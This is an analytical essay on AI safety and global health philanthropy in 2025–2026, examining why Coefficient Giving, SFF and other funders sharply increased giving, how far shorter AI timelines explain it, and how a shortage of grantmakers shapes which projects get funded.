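The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) seems to have nearly doubled its giving, with the increase coming from a new donor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was its only donor until Moskovitz joined him in the main round of 2026. Tallinn is giving $34.1 million in that round, almost exactly what the fund recommended in all of 2025, and Moskovitz is giving the other $29.0 million. Tallinn has increased his giving outside the fund, with at least $5 million for a prize to encourage AI companies to inspect one another's security and a tentative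 $10 million for Lightcone Commons, a new system for making joint grants.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of SFF's money that year went to AI. It also found that many organisations SFF had supported before had turned mainly to AI in the past year or two, so a funder that only renewed its grants would still have moved towards AI.

The Long-Term Future Fund did not grow. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, when it closed in August 2026. Its successor's expected $4 million for 2026 is about the old fund's yearly average. *Closing the LTFF*, the departing managers' announcement, says they thought they had more valuable things to do, and that many of the grants that excited them most, such as those to individuals and companies, created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. It doesn't cite a lack of money or a change in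 timelines as a reason for closing.

The main government funding in Manifund's bulletin is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pool of over £27 million. That is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August. Some of the pool comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies, so the government's own contribution is smaller.

Other funders say less about timelines than Coefficient Giving does. Manifund's profiles of the eight largest describe their priorities without giving any funder's AI timeline. The closest is the profile of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which exists to fill time-sensitive gaps quickly and may grow from $15 million to $40 million. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, has a deadline in mind based on when it expects new donations. It cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth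 could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy, and her view that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field can grow in time to use it.

### What caused the rise?

Global health is a useful comparison because Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures control that budget too. Coefficient Giving had promised GiveWell, which finds cost-effective charities, $300 million over three years from October 2023, an average of $100 million a year. It then allocated $175 million for 2026 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). Seven months later, it raised the 2026 allocation to $1 billion, almost six times as much (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

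| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations (average for 2024 and 2025) | $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

AI safety funding grew about sixfold in two years, while biosecurity funding grew at least fivefold and GiveWell's allocation tenfold. If shorter AI timelines were the main cause of this growth, AI safety funding should have grown much faster than the other two. Biosecurity is a weak comparison, because AI may help people make dangerous pathogens. GiveWell's allocation is a better comparison, since its charities mostly deliver things like vaccines and bed nets, which have much less to do with AI.

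Coefficient Giving ranked the reasons for its decision on GiveWell funding. The most important was that it expected more money later from Good Ventures and other donors. AI progress was a secondary reason, since safe transformative AI could make the world so rich that it needs less aid, which favours helping people sooner. The third was that Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster.

The comparison is flawed because GiveWell's charities can absorb extra money more easily than most grantees, so their allocation changes unusually sharply when Coefficient Giving accepts less cost-effective grants. In 2026, Coefficient Giving halved the benefit per dollar that it requires in global health. With η = 0.3, a funder that halves the benefit it requires of its last dollar will spend 2.7 times as much. The same change in AI safety would have raised spending from $351 million to about $940 million,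 even without a new forecast. Coefficient Giving has not said whether it lowered its standard for AI by that much.

Many of the changes in how Coefficient Giving makes grants also appeared in its global health work. One day before Project Tailwind opened, its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announced a programme to start new funds with grants of up to $50 million or more. Its largest grant ever is $212 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, well above Resolution's $160 million. One would expect bigger grants and new organisations from any funder with much more money to give, but the short-timelines team is harder to explain that way.

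Some of the rise reflects growth in Good Ventures' available assets, which by December 2025 were roughly 50% higher than at the end of 2023, according to Coefficient Giving. If AI safety funding had grown at the same rate, it would have risen from $168 million to $252 million. The actual increase was about four times what that growth can explain. In the simple spending formula, with a 5% return and η = 0.3, shorter timelines alone would quadruple the pace of spending only if the funder's median fell from twelve years to less than four. Some forecasters have made updates that large, but a funder that hedges and calls its own projections uncertain probably has not.

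The donors' overall pace has risen. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) gives the couple's fortune as $20 billion in its headline and Moskovitz's as $10 billion in the text. It puts their giving in 2025 at more than $600 million, or 3–6% of their wealth. The commitments to AI safety and GiveWell in 2026 total $2 billion, which is 10–20% of the same fortunes if Good Ventures pays for nearly all of them. In the simple formula, spending 10% a year fits a median of about eight years. But half of the $2 billion is for global health, Coefficient Giving calls the GiveWell increase a one-off, and the couple may be richer now.

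Earlier years also suggest that shorter timelines alone are not enough to raise spending. AI researchers' timelines shortened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but SFF gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy later judged that it was still spending too slowly in 2024. The sharpest revisions, in November 2026, came too late to have caused the $1 billion plan.

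The causes are hard to separate because AI progress drives most of them. Better models make transformative AI look closer, give researchers more to experiment on, and raise the value of shares that donors may later give away. A fall in AI share prices with no change in forecasts would help to show which cause matters most. Coefficient Giving would probably keep spending quickly if timelines are its main reason, but slow down if it is mainly counting on future donors.

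On the evidence so far, changes in timelines probably explain less than half of the increase in funding. They seem to matter more for how Coefficient Giving uses its staff, since it set up a team for short timelines and its AI teams say they started recruiting founders for the same reason. Its account of its motives deserves some weight, but it comes from a post inviting people to start AI safety organisations, which is likely to emphasise urgency.

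### Too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its growth. In May 2026, its AI teams expected each new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. They said that when they hired one person fewer, the money usually sat in an account for another year. They often hired fewer people than planned, and they extended the deadline for that hiring round because too few people had applied.

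One reader, who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF, said that five organisations, including METR and MATS, could each put another $10 million to good use. SFF brings in temporary evaluators who spend a month or two on grants like these. The reader argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

The head of the hiring team replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants to depend less on its largest funder, because its next project is useful but falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, because it only recently found a use for more money, or because nobody has had time to review it yet. Most of the new staff's time would probably go to working out what the field lacks and recruiting founders, which takes much longer than assessing applications. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving already supported almost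 all of the five organisations.

The reply only partly answers the objection. If an organisation is waiting for a review, a quick top-up would help, and $50 million for all five would take just 5% of the year's budget. Temporary evaluators could do some of that, but they would be less help with founding a new organisation.

A shortage of grantmakers also changes which projects get money. Suppose a $100,000 grant and a $10 million grant take equally long to investigate, and the larger does 30% less good per dollar. The larger grant still does 70 times as much good per hour of the grantmaker's time. A busy funder will therefore favour large grants, and early-stage projects may suffer. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes many small projects that fall below the large funders' thresholds, some of which may need only $30,000 to survive another quarter. EA Funds' new fund is meant to fill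 this gap, mostly with grants below $150,000, but it started with only about $1 million.

Small donors have fewer vetted funds to choose from. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, had evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund but decided it couldn't apply that evaluation to the fund's successor, which has a new team.

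Large donors can also rely on other people's judgement. Moskovitz's money now reaches grantees through SFF and Lightcone Commons, both of which use part-time evaluators. SFF also gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000–500,000 each for quick grants. Coefficient Giving has passed its career-change grants to BlueDot Impact. Coefficient Giving's technical team also takes on MATS fellows, who help lead investigations and have about as much freedom as a newly hired grantmaker.

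Relying on other people's judgement has its own problems. The head of the company that runs SFF's main round admitted that the 2026 round caused delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go ahead. Lightcone Commons expected to give about $45 million in its first round but, according to Manifund, had not published a list of grants by 1 November.

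*Closing the LTFF* doubts that more hours of evaluation would solve the biggest problem. It says the field most needs people who notice important things others have missed and act on them. Full-time grantmaking may not develop that ability, so the old fund relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded. If this is right, doubling the number of grantmakers would move money faster but would not improve the choice of projects much.

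New grantmakers don't always need long experience. The head of the hiring team listed four people hired straight out of university or around graduate school, all of whom moved a lot of money in their first 18 months. A critic noted that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. Teams can also take on only so many beginners before they need more managers. If new staff take a year to become fully effective and transformative AI is two years away, a funder that starts hiring only after its forecast changes will lose half the time it has left.
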